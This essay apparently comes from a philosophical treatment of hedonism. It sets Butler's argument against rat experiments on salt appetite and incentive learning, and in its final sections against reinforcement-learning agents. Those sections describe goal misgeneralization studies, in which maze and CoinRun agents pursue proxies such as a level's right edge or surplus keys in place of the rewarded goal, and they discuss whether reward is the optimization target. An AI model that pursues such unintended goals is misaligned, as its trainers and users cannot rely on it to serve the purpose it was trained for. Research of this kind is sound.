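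Dietz answers that rational beliefs require evidence, so a rational Jones would have trouble believing in his own pleasure, and therefore trouble getting any. This explains well why the trick seems like cheating, but it limits the conclusion to rational people who want only pleasure. A foolishly optimistic Jones might still be happy. Even a rational Jones might get pleasure if a doctor he had good reason to trust told him, wrongly, that a sugar pill would cheer him up. He would have evidence for his belief, and if Heathwood is right that the desire and the belief are enough, he would be pleased.

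A further desire may not help Jones if it is for someone else's pleasure. Suppose he comes to want his neighbour to be happy. If she wants her tomatoes to ripen, their ripening can please her, and her pleasure can then please him. But if she wants only her own pleasure and his, neither can be pleased until the other is. Dietz argues that if Butler's idea about pleasure is right, a whole group of people who wanted only their own and each other's pleasure would get none. At least one of them would have to want something other than pleasure.

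### What Jones can still enjoy

A hedonist can object that Jones isn't nearly as badly off as this. Feinberg listed sweetness, hot baths, the August sun, erotic sensations, perfume and massage among the sensory pleasures. When he described Jones, he ruled out the sun, which only burns him, and the other sex, but he never mentioned food or baths. These pleasures seem to need no earlier desire, so Jones may well like a toffee if someone hands him one.

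The toffee may also make satisfaction possible. Jones wants pleasure, and the sweet taste is a pleasure, so he has got what he wanted and can be glad of it. His satisfaction is the satisfaction of his desire for pleasure, which the taste fulfilled, so the regress stops there. Next time he will not need the doctor's mistake, because the sight of the tin will give him good evidence that pleasure is coming.

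Feinberg could reply that a Jones who lives for toffee and hot baths is one of his gourmets, and that most people are not like that. If Butler and Feinberg thought that a person who wants only pleasure can enjoy nothing, they were wrong. But the possibility of such a person does not show that we are like him. People also get satisfaction from winning games, finishing books and hearing that their friends are well. The hedonist has to explain how someone who ultimately wants only pleasure could come to enjoy those things.

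### The hockey player

Games are the hedonist's best example, because people often start playing just for fun, but Butler's supporters use them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his objection with a person who benefits from playing hockey, but would not benefit unless she wanted to play for its own sake. It then suggests that an egoist could reply that she may well want to play, but her welfare could consist in satisfying desires about herself, including the desire to play. This reply helps an egoist more than a hedonist, because her desire to play hockey, though it concerns herself, is still a desire for something other than pleasure.

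The hedonist can do better with an account that Sidgwick gave in the *Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick thought that before a game starts, an ordinary player has no desire to win and may find it hard to imagine that winning would please him. He wants the excitement of the contest, but he can't enjoy it fully unless he also wants to win, at least temporarily. The competition produces this desire. As the desire grows stronger, he enjoys the contest more, and victory, which he did not care about at first, "comes to afford a keen enjoyment".

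Sidgwick thought the same thing happens in more serious pursuits. A man who finds his life dull may take up scientific or charitable work just to have something to do. At first it irritates him. Then he begins to care about the result, as he had foreseen, partly through sympathy with the people he works with and partly through his own effort, and the work becomes a pleasure.

Suppose a woman joins a hockey club for fun. By the second half of her first match she badly wants to win, and she is delighted when her team does. A hedonist might say that her desire to win is derived entirely from her desire to enjoy herself. If so, someone who ultimately wanted only pleasure could still enjoy winning.

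But her desire to win does not look like a derived desire. Her fun comes from the struggle and ends with the final whistle whether she wins or loses, unlike relief from a toothache, which comes from the dentist's appointment. *Wanting* to win increases her fun, so her desire for fun gives her a reason to get herself to care about winning, but it doesn't make winning a means to the fun. By the second half, she seems to want victory for its own sake, even though a desire for pleasure led her to want it. Sidgwick drew the same conclusion about the man who took up useful work. He thought it would be a "palpable mistake" to treat the pleasure of succeeding as the object of the desire that makes success pleasant.

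The hedonist can answer that the player wants to win because she expects to enjoy having won. In later matches that may be true, since she will remember the first one. She may also look forward to the applause, or to a drink with her team. But if Sidgwick is right, she had no such expectation at the start of the first match. If she then enjoyed winning only because she had come to want it, the hedonist still has to explain how that desire arose.

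If a hockey player wants to win for its own sake, Jones could perhaps take up hockey and be happy, but he would then no longer want only happiness. He might find that change hard to make in practice. Sidgwick agreed with Hutcheson that we can cultivate a feeling such as benevolence for the sake of its pleasures but can't produce it at will, so Jones might play a whole match without coming to care about the score.

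### Whether satisfaction requires an intrinsic desire

The hedonist's explanation would be easier if getting something one wants only as a means could bring satisfaction. In one sense it clearly can. For example, a father whose daughter has a fever drives around at night looking for an open pharmacy, and he is overjoyed when he sees a lit sign. He wants the pharmacy only for the medicine, and the medicine only for his daughter, so he can be very glad to get something he doesn't want for its own sake.

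There are two ways to explain his joy. Perhaps getting something pleases a person whenever he wanted it strongly enough, whatever his reason for wanting it. Or perhaps the pharmacy pleases him only because it brings his daughter's recovery closer, in which case his joy depends on what he ultimately wants. The second explanation seems better here. If he learned that the shelves were empty, the sign would not comfort him. If his wife phoned to say that the fever had gone, he would be delighted about that and no longer care about the pharmacy.

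Suppose Jones has no sensory pleasures and starts collecting stamps, wanting each one only for the satisfaction of getting it. If a strong desire for something is enough to make getting it pleasant, a rare stamp can please him, and even a person who wants only satisfaction can have some. But if a means pleases us only by bringing us closer to what we ultimately want, the stamp can please him only by bringing him closer to the satisfaction of getting it, which is the same circle as before. Feinberg's argument therefore needs the second explanation to be true. Dietz's condition for pleasure assumes something similar, because it requires the person to want something for its own sake.

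The answer also affects Sober's objection. Suppose again that a man is glad to hear that his sister's ship has docked, and that he expects no other benefit from it, such as her company or a present. If only strength matters, he could have wanted the ship to dock just for the gladness he expected to feel. If a means pleases us only by bringing us closer to an end, the hedonist has to name some further pleasure that the docking brings closer, and there is none. Butler's argument would then show that the man wanted the ship to dock for its own sake. The argument would not work where a person expects some other benefit, as Lincoln may have expected relief from distress.

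An experiment could test this by breaking the link between a means and its end just as a person gets the means. Suppose people work for tokens that they can exchange for a prize, and some of them learn, as they receive a token, that they have already won the prize another way. If the token no longer pleases them, their pleasure in it probably depended on the prize. If it still does, either a strong desire was enough or they had come to want tokens for their own sake. To tell which, the experimenter could offer them the chance to work for more tokens that they cannot exchange for anything. If people who were pleased with the last token refuse, that would be evidence that a derived desire can bring satisfaction by itself.

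The results might be hard to interpret, because delight at winning the prize could mask a small pleasure in the token or be mistaken for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related test for egoism: whether our desires for other things fade once those things are no longer connected to our own welfare. It reports that evidence of this "has not been forthcoming". That test concerns whether a desire is derived, not whether fulfilling a derived desire is pleasant, so an experimenter would need both tests.

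Everyday experience mostly supports the view that a means pleases us because of its end, but some cases are awkward. A man who has written "post the letter" on a list may enjoy crossing it off even after he learns that nobody needs the letter. Perhaps he wanted to post it strongly enough for posting it to please him. Or perhaps he likes finishing things and wants to do so for its own sake.

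## Rats short of salt, which want it before they have enjoyed it

Adult humans have already enjoyed most of the things they want, so it is hard to tell whether they want those things because they remember enjoying them. Researchers know much more about what a laboratory rat has tasted, and they can put it into a bodily state it has never been in before. This lets them test whether the rat will want something that has only ever disgusted it.

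### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats to expect a mouthful of salt. Whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall, accompanied by a sound such as a tone, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Normal rats gaped in disgust at it. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a sugar solution, and nothing followed a third lever. The rats received the solutions whether or not they touched the levers.

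The rats soon learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers injected the rats one night with two drugs that imitate the signals the brain receives when the body lacks sodium. Laboratory rats don't normally run short of salt, so these rats had never had a chance to learn that salt tastes good when they need it. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any solution.

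The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the lever's place on the wall before the lever had come out.

The other two levers served as controls, because if the injections had simply made the rats restless, or keen on levers in general, the rats should have paid more attention to those levers too. They approached the sugar lever no more than before and almost entirely ignored the third. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive.

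Later that day the researchers resumed giving the salt solution. The rats now responded mostly with the tongue movements and paw licking that sugar normally produces. They did this about 40 times as often as they had in response to salt on any earlier day. Enjoying the salt did not make the lever any more attractive.

After several days of free access to salt, the rats lost most of their interest in the lever, even though they had not tasted the very strong solution again. This reversal is weaker evidence than the first test because by then the rats had enjoyed the strong solution once and had been drinking a milder one in their cages.

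Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula, which in simplified form is:

present value of the cue = *r* + log *κ* + *γV*

Here *r* is what the rat has learned about the cue, *κ* represents its present bodily state, and *γV* is the value of later events, discounted because they are further off. In the state in which the rat was trained, *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. Suppose that value is −2 and salt deficiency raises log *κ* to 5. Leaving later events aside, the cue is now worth +3. A strong enough need can make a bad cue good because the formula adds the two terms. If it multiplied the learned value by a positive number instead, the cue would stay negative. But the formula describes the reversal more than it explains it, because *κ* has to rise for the salt lever and not for the sugar lever, and the formula does not determine which things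 a particular need makes attractive.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Robinson and Berridge use "wanting" as a technical term for the pull that makes a cue hard to ignore and draws an animal towards it. They use "liking" for an animal's positive reaction to a taste, which they measure by filming its mouth and paws. Neither term implies that the animal is aware of anything.

The idea behind the salt experiment goes back to the 1970s, when, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Dalbir Bindra suggested that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to attract. In the 1980s Frederick Toates added that this power depends on the animal's present state, much as Cabanac had found for the pleasantness of tastes. The sight of food should therefore attract a hungry animal more than a full one.

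Some of the evidence that "wanting" and "liking" can change separately comes from experiments on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the research and added a new study of rats whose brains had lost most of their dopamine. They concluded that dopamine affects how strongly a reward attracts an animal, but not how pleasant the animal finds it. "Liking" seems to depend more on opioids and endocannabinoids, which the brain also produces.

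Wanting and enjoying also seem to be partly separate in people. Garson mentions patients with Parkinson's disease who compulsively want more of their medication, L-DOPA, although they don't enjoy it much and may know that they don't. He also describes Berridge's hypothesis that repeated use of a drug makes the brain's dopamine system oversensitive to it, so that addicts keep wanting the drug long after it has stopped giving them much pleasure.

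Dopamine's part in the appetite for salt is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region closely involved in motivation, did not change salt appetite, but shutting down the region itself reduced the motivation for salt. So even if "wanting" and "liking" are distinct, "wanting" may not depend on dopamine in the same way for every reward.

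The salt experiment did not separate "wanting" from "liking". More than 80 per cent of the rats showed some "liking" reactions to the salt lever towards the end of the periods when it was out, before they had tasted any salt while short of it. The rats were attracted to the lever without having enjoyed the strong salt before, but they may have felt some pleasure while nibbling the lever.

### Rats that had to taste first

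Experiments by Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues seem to show the opposite. They trained rats to work for food or drink, changed how hungry or thirsty the rats were, and tested whether this changed how hard they worked.

In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (1992), Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a sweet drink. Before the training, half of the rats had tried the drink while thirsty, and the other half had tried it after drinking as much water as they liked. After the training, the researchers let half of each group drink freely and kept the others thirsty. They then gave the rats the lever but no drink, so that the rats could not discover during the test how the drink now tasted. The average number of presses, as a percentage of the number in the last training session, was:

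| State when they first tried the drink | State in the test | Presses |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

When the rats were no longer thirsty, only those that had already tried the drink in that state pressed less for it. The others kept pressing about as much as thirsty rats did. They appear to have pressed even more, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a further experiment with 36 rats, pressing a lever earned one drink and pulling a chain earned another. Each rat had tried one of the drinks while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had tried while not thirsty, so the effect depended on what each action produced.

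Dickinson and Balleine call this process incentive learning. It also happens when a need becomes stronger or changes from one kind to another. Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to work for sugar water and for food pellets, and then made them thirsty. Sugar water is more useful to a thirsty rat than dry pellets, but the rats worked harder for it only if they had already had both while thirsty. Rats that become hungrier also do not work harder for a food until they have eaten some of it while hungrier. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports the same result for a drop in hunger, though the size of the effect depended on how much training the rats had received.

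*Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a puzzling difference between the salt-starved rats and the thirsty ones. The salt-starved rats acted as if they knew that salt would now be especially satisfying, although they had never found it so. The thirsty rats acted as if they knew this about sugar water only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

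Animals have an inborn appetite for salt, but that doesn't seem to explain the result, because Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which rats newly short of salt failed to work for it until they had tasted it again. They think the two kinds of experiment test different processes. A cue brings back the sensation of saltiness, and the rat's present state immediately gives that sensation a new value. A rat deciding whether to work for something relies on its memory of how good the thing was, and that memory stays the same until the rat tries the thing again. Cues and actions are not always easy to separate, though. In at least one earlier study, salt-starved rats immediately pressed more on a lever that had earned salt, perhaps because the lever was also a cue for it.

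### Dickinson's account of what pleasure is for

Dickinson thinks incentive learning explains why animals feel pleasure at all. As Garson describes his theory, two systems control behaviour. One consists of reflexes, habits and learned associations, and mostly responds to what the body needs. The other contains something like beliefs and desires, and can have almost any goal, including harmful ones. Pleasure and pain connect the two systems. When a thirsty rat drinks sugar water, its body responds well and it feels pleasure, which makes it value sugar water more as a goal.

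He used nausea to show the two systems in conflict. A rat drinks sugar water and feels sick some hours later. It now has an aversion to sugar water but keeps seeking it, because it has not yet learned that the taste will make it feel sick. When it drinks some again, it feels sick at once and soon stops seeking it.

On this theory, conscious feeling has a practical function. Walter Veit proposes a related view in *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness*. Frankish (2025) reports in *Closing the Cartesian Bureau de Change* that Veit traces consciousness to an ancient system of hedonic valence, which registers things as good or bad. However, Anselme and Robinson (2015) argue in *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness* that both "wanting" and "liking" depend on unconscious mechanisms. If they are right, a rat that licks its paws after tasting something sweet may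 not be feeling the pleasure that Dickinson's theory requires.

*Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events* (Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues, 2009) raises a more direct difficulty. The researchers trained rats that had gone only two hours without food to work for sugar solution. They then let some of the rats taste the solution after 23 hours without food, and measured how much the rats liked it by how fast they licked. Before the tasting, some rats received naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, in one of three brain regions.

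Without naloxone, hungrier rats licked faster, and in a later test they worked harder. Naloxone in the nucleus accumbens or the ventral pallidum prevented the faster licking, but the rats still worked harder later. With naloxone in the basolateral amygdala, the rats licked faster but did not work harder later. So a rat's signs of enjoyment and the value it placed on the sugar could each increase without the other.

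If Dickinson were right, blocking the extra pleasure should have prevented the rats from learning that the sugar had become more valuable. He could reply that licking speed is a crude measure of what a rat feels. The evidence that naloxone stopped the increase in licking is also fairly weak, since the researchers calculated that no increase was only about two to three times as probable as the alternative. And the drug did not make the sugar less pleasant than usual, so ordinary pleasure may have been enough to teach the rats its value. But the results count against the simplest version of the theory, in which the amount of pleasure an animal feels determines how much it values the food.

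### Whether pleasure or desire came first

According to the intrinsic hedonist, the rats should have been drawn to salt only if they expected pleasure or relief from it. Tilley replied to Kames that such expectations can come from past pleasures or from someone else's testimony. Neither could have led the rats to expect pleasure from the strong salt, since it had always disgusted them and rats can't understand testimony. The experiment therefore shows that an animal can be drawn to a thing without having *learned* that it is pleasant.

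The rats might still have had an expectation of pleasure that they did not learn. On Robinson and Berridge's account, the lever's new value reflected how good saltiness would be in the rats' new state, and a hedonist could call that an expectation of pleasure. But the only evidence for this expectation is that the rats approached the lever, which we could equally well describe as wanting salt. Sober's objection to Butler requires the expectation and the desire to be separate, with one causing the other.

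The hedonist might instead point to the "liking" reactions and say that the lever itself gave the rats pleasure. The timing counts against this, since the rats approached at once and showed these reactions towards the end. Or the rats may have found the lack of salt unpleasant and been looking for relief. But salt had never brought them relief either, so this explanation also requires an unlearned expectation.

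The incentive-learning experiments fit hedonism better. A rat that works harder for a food only after it has enjoyed the food while hungry looks very much as if it is acting on an expectation of pleasure. But Dickinson explains the same behaviour by saying that the pleasure raised the value of the food, and that the rat now works for the food itself. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

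Both results fit Hume's account of hunger. The attraction to the salt lever resembles the original hunger he describes, and incentive learning resembles the secondary desire that comes with knowing what eating is like. But Hume thought the secondary desire was for the pleasure, while Dickinson thinks it is for the food.

### Why "wanting" may not be desire

Philosophers usually think of a desire as directed at an object or outcome, and as combining with beliefs about how to get it. For example, if the woman with a toothache learned that her dentist had retired, she would phone another.

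The salt-starved rats, by contrast, nibbled a metal lever, although nibbling it had never brought them any salt. If a hungry man similarly licked the sign outside a restaurant, we would hesitate to explain it by what he wanted and believed. The rats' "wanting" seems to have attached to the cue instead of guiding them to the salt.

The rats in the lever-and-chain experiment are better candidates for having desires. They performed one action less often but not the other, depending on which drink each action had earned and what they had learned about that drink. We would expect roughly this of an animal that wants a drink and knows how to get it.

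The clearest evidence of wanting before enjoyment is therefore of limited help to Butler, because it involves the kind of wanting that is least like a desire. The rats that behaved more as if they had desires had to try the drink before their new bodily state changed how hard they worked for it. The salt experiment cannot refute hedonism on its own, because hedonism is a theory about what people ultimately desire, but it makes it harder to maintain that all of an animal's motivation begins with a pleasure it remembers.

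People may sometimes be moved in the same way as the salt-starved rats. Garson thinks the patients who crave L-DOPA are at least a problem for ordinary hedonism. But he thinks a decisive refutation would need a well-documented case of a person who strongly wants something while believing it will bring no pleasure at all, and he adds that there seems to be no such case. An addict who expects little enjoyment from the next dose may still expect some, or may hope to feel less wretched.

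### Pleasure as an aim and pleasure as a reinforcer

Garson uses Dickinson's theory to support reinforcement hedonism (R-hedonism), the view that pleasure sustains our desires but need not be what we desire. He calls the ordinary view inferential hedonism (I-hedonism) because, on that view, a person starts with a desire for pleasure and infers what else to want from beliefs about what will bring pleasure.

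According to R-hedonism, a desire can persist even if it is never fulfilled. Garson's example is a monk whose lifelong desire for sex persists because he enjoys imagining sex. Similarly, a man may enjoy the thought of revenge for years while knowing that revenge itself would give him no joy.

Garson thinks Butler and Bentham can both be right on this view. Butler was right that we desire food, fame and our friends' happiness, and that pleasure is usually a by-product of getting them. Bentham was right that pleasure and pain govern us, if he meant that they determine which desires we keep. Garson accepts that I-hedonists can explain Dickinson's findings too. He prefers R-hedonism because he thinks we have independent reasons to reject I-hedonism, chiefly Sober and Wilson's argument about parental care. That argument does not transfer easily to R-hedonism, because it assumes that the rival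 designs use the same mental machinery and so make similar demands on the body, whereas R-hedonism involves different machinery from its rivals.

The salt-starved rats are compatible with R-hedonism, which is about what maintains a desire, not what starts it. Wassum and colleagues' results are more of a threat. Garson says it would be a problem for his view if pleasure and the strengthening of desires had a common cause and neither affected the other. The naloxone experiments suggest something close to this, with hunger making sugar more pleasant through one set of brain regions and more valuable through another. Garson also admits that he has no argument against a further mechanism that strengthens desires without pleasure. It is much easier to believe the weaker claim that pleasure is *one* of the things that strengthen desires.

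### The argument from moral education

Feinberg reports a common argument for egoism that depends on confusing pleasure as an aim with pleasure as a reinforcer. The egoist argues that children learn to behave well only through rewards and punishments, and that people in general have behaved well only when they stood to gain, so pleasure and pain must be what motivates them.

Suppose that two parents praise their daughter whenever she shares her sweets with her brother, and send her to her room when she snatches his. After a year she shares without prompting. The training could have worked in either of two ways:

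- She has learned that sharing brings praise. She wants the praise, and wants to share only as a means to it.
- The praise made sharing enjoyable, and the enjoyment strengthened a desire that her brother should have some sweets too. She now wants this for its own sake.

The egoist assumes the first, but the parents would have done the same things either way, so their method cannot show what their daughter wants. Similarly, rewarding an AI system shapes its policy without determining what the system aims at. A better test is whether she shares when she is sure that nobody will ever find out. She would then have no reason to share if she wants only praise, but she would if she wants her brother to have sweets. R-hedonism implies, however, that this desire would eventually fade if neither sharing nor the thought of it ever pleased her.

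Feinberg agrees that reward and punishment are probably indispensable in bringing up children. But he warns that a child who thinks they are the *only* reasons to behave well will have no reason to do so when she is sure she won't be caught. He thinks moral education succeeds when it produces people who do the right thing "simply because it is right". An egoist can reply that parents may hope for this, but no child has ever turned out that way. Feinberg doesn't show otherwise in that passage. But the egoist's argument was supposed to establish egoism from the way children learn, and it fails if the same training could have produced either a child who cares only about reward and punishment or one who does right for its own sake.

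Its premise is doubtful as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the fact that some children need rewards and punishments to become kind does not show that all kindness comes from them. It cites Warneken and Tomasello's finding (2007) that children as young as 14 months spontaneously help someone who seems to need it, and calls it implausible that they have already learned that helping benefits them. The egoist could still say that children are born with this belief, much as one might say that the rats were born expecting to enjoy salt when they needed it. Such a belief would let the theory explain the finding, but a toddler's helping is no better evidence for it than for a simple wish to help.

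## A maze agent whose reward is fixed by its trainer

It is easier for the trainer of a small AI system to find out what reward has taught it to want than for parents to find out what a year of praise has taught their daughter to want. The trainer sets the reward and can later separate things that always went together in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes doing this with agents that play simple video games. The agents are primitive compared with the AI systems of 2026, but their training is simple enough to see how the reward affected them.

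### The coin and the cheese

In one of the games, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent was a neural network that received the screen image and chose a move. It trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps.

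The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

The same thing happened in a maze where the agent, drawn as a mouse, earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese. In training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In another version the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where the line was in its way, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, although its training had favoured neither the colour nor the shape.

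A game with keys and chests is closer to the dispute about derived desires. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. A woman with a toothache loses interest in the dentist once the pain has gone, but this agent kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest. It may also differ from a miser who first wanted money for what it could buy, because it may never have pursued keys as a means to chests. Going to keys had led to reward, which was enough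 for training to strengthen the habit.

Varying the training reduces the problem. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the CoinRun agent went for the coin much more often in the test. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But the maze agent relied on the cheese's usual location until the region where it could appear was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the failure to training that rarely includes situations that distinguish the two goals. It proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score.

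Later work has also made it harder to say that such an agent has a single wrong goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of the maze networks, trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them to reach a second object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90 per cent of the rest,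 even though training had never required the agents to choose between two rewarded objects. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour, whereas the mouse had chosen the yellow gem over the line, so it may be hard to guess in advance which feature an agent will follow.

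Langosco and colleagues suggest a way to decide whether a network like this has a goal at all. They ask whether an agent's path is easier to explain as heading for a particular place or as following a fixed rule about what to do on meeting a wall or an empty square. They tried this on paths they had generated themselves in a simple grid. Paths to the goal's old and new locations were each classed as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, while a path that mostly wandered at random scored about 0.07. This is a reasonable test of whether talk of goals helps to predict what an agent does, but it can't show that the agent wants anything in the way a hungry woman wants bread. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in more complicated games.

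### One step of training

The CoinRun agent learned by a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than usual. In its basic form the rule is:

change in parameters = step size × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network that determine how likely each action is. The gradient is the direction in which to change them to make the action just taken more likely. The baseline is usually an estimate of the expected reward, so that only a better-than-expected result makes an action more likely.

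Suppose an agent can go left or right, and has one parameter for each. Its probability of going right is

*e*^(right) / (*e*^(right) + *e*^(left))

where "right" and "left" stand for the two parameters. Both start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The agent happens to go right and touches a coin that pays 1. Let the step size be 1 and the baseline 0.

1. The gradient for the action taken is 1 minus its probability, which is 0.5. For the other action it is −0.5.
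2. Multiplying by the step size and the reward leaves these numbers unchanged, so the parameter for right rises to 0.5 and the parameter for left falls to −0.5.
3. The probability of going right is now *e*^0.5 / (*e*^0.5 + *e*^−0.5), or about 0.73.

If the agent goes right again and finds another coin, the probability rises to about 0.82. If the baseline had been 1, the first coin would not have changed the probability.

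The agent does not need to represent reward for this calculation to work. The reward goes into the rule that adjusts the network, and the network receives only the picture on the screen. The agent also does not need to have wanted the coin, since it went right by chance. The real agents made many moves before they reached a coin, so their training had to give each move credit for later reward. Their training also used a version of the method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), that limits how far one update can change the policy. Neither complication requires the agent to know about reward.

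Where an agent starts can also matter a great deal. If there had been a coin on the left as well, whichever way the agent went first would have become more likely, so it would probably have gone that way again and strengthened the habit further. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. Both coins give the same reward, so the reward can't explain why the agent ends up preferring one side.

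### Whether the coin's reward depends on a goal

Butler thought that bread pleases only someone who already has an appetite for food. The coin, by contrast, gives a reward of 10 to any agent that reaches it, whether the agent was looking for coins, was running to the right-hand wall, or hit it by accident. Langosco and colleagues had to estimate how often an agent that acted as if the coin were invisible would hit it anyway, because those accidental hits also counted as successes.

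An agent's dispositions affect its reward only by affecting whether it gets the coin. An agent that tends to go right collects more coins, but this tendency doesn't change how much reward a coin gives once collected. That amount is what matters for the comparison with Butler, because his point about the bread concerned someone who already had the food in his mouth.

The goal that comes before the reward belongs to the trainer, who wanted an agent that collects coins and wrote the scoring rule for that reason. The nearest human comparison is probably a newborn's liking for sugar. The comparison is imperfect because a large dose of glucose can make sugar unpleasant, whereas the thousandth coin brings the same reward as the first.

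So Butler's premise is false of this agent's reward. His conclusion may still be true of the agent, if we are willing to say that it has goals. It pursues the right-hand end of the level, or keys, neither of which is its reward. It came to pursue them because they went together with reward in training, not because it had to want them already to get reward. Training can therefore produce the kind of motivation Butler defended even though the reward, unlike pleasure as he understood it, does not depend on a prior desire.

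A hedonist can reply that the pleasure an agent expects is what matters. Perhaps the agent runs past the coin because it expects its reward at the end of the level. Checking this requires a closer look at training.

### Three candidates for pleasure

Reward is not the only number in reinforcement learning that people compare to pleasure. PPO trains a network with two outputs. One, the actor, chooses the moves. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and this estimate is the value of the present state, written *V*. A third number, the prediction error, measures how much better or worse things turned out than the critic had estimated:

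prediction error = *r* + *γV*(next state) − *V*(state)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. If the game ends when the agent reaches the place where the coin should be, the value of the next state is 0. For a coin that pays 1, the three numbers are then:

| What happens | Reward | Value estimate just before | Prediction error |
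|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finds an unexpected coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent finds a fully predicted coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A fully predicted coin is missing | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The reward determines which habits last, as reinforcement hedonists think pleasure does. But it is hard to see how it could be anything like a feeling in the agent. Once training has stopped, the researchers still record the reward, but it no longer affects the agent. If they changed the coin's reward from 10 to 0 during a test, the agent would behave exactly as before.

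The value estimate is more like an expectation of pleasure, so it can be used to test the hedonist's reply. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So far, this is consistent with the hedonist's claim that the agent runs to the wall because it expects reward there.

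The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed the estimate would have stayed there or come back. The actor had learned to move right.

This is good evidence that the agent was not guided by an expectation of reward, or at least not by the only one anyone has found in it. Its behaviour could diverge from that expectation because every training game ended at the coin beside the wall, so the actor had no experience beyond the coin from which to learn to stop. The hedonist could suppose that the actor contains a second, hidden estimate that favours going right, but the only evidence for it would be that the agent goes right. Similarly, the only evidence that the salt-starved rats expected pleasure was that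 they approached the lever.

Prediction error looks more promising for Butler because it depends on the agent's prior state, but that state is an expectation rather than a desire. The same coin produces an error of 1 in one agent and 0 in another, much as the same bread pleases a hungry woman and not a full one. But a person can fully expect rain without wanting it. The error also changes in the wrong direction for Butler, since it is largest when the agent had attached no value to its situation, which is when he would predict no pleasure, and zero when the value estimate was highest.

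Prediction error is also a poor match for satisfaction, because a man who is certain that his breakfast will arrive in ten minutes still enjoys it. Disappointment requires a prior desire as well as an expectation, so the missing coin in the table is not enough to show disappointment, though it may look like it. Prediction error is closer to surprise, and so to the pleasure of the woman who turned a corner and smelled violets, although she might like them just as much the next day, when she knew they were there.

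None of the three numbers therefore depends on a prior goal the way Butler thought pleasure depends on a prior desire. This results from how the trainer set up the game, since a trainer could instead compute the reward from the agent's own goals.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

The CoinRun agent probably has no representation of reward to aim at. A more capable agent could have one, and researchers disagree about whether training would make it seek reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward would probably not be its main goal. Under his test, an agent that optimises reward would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

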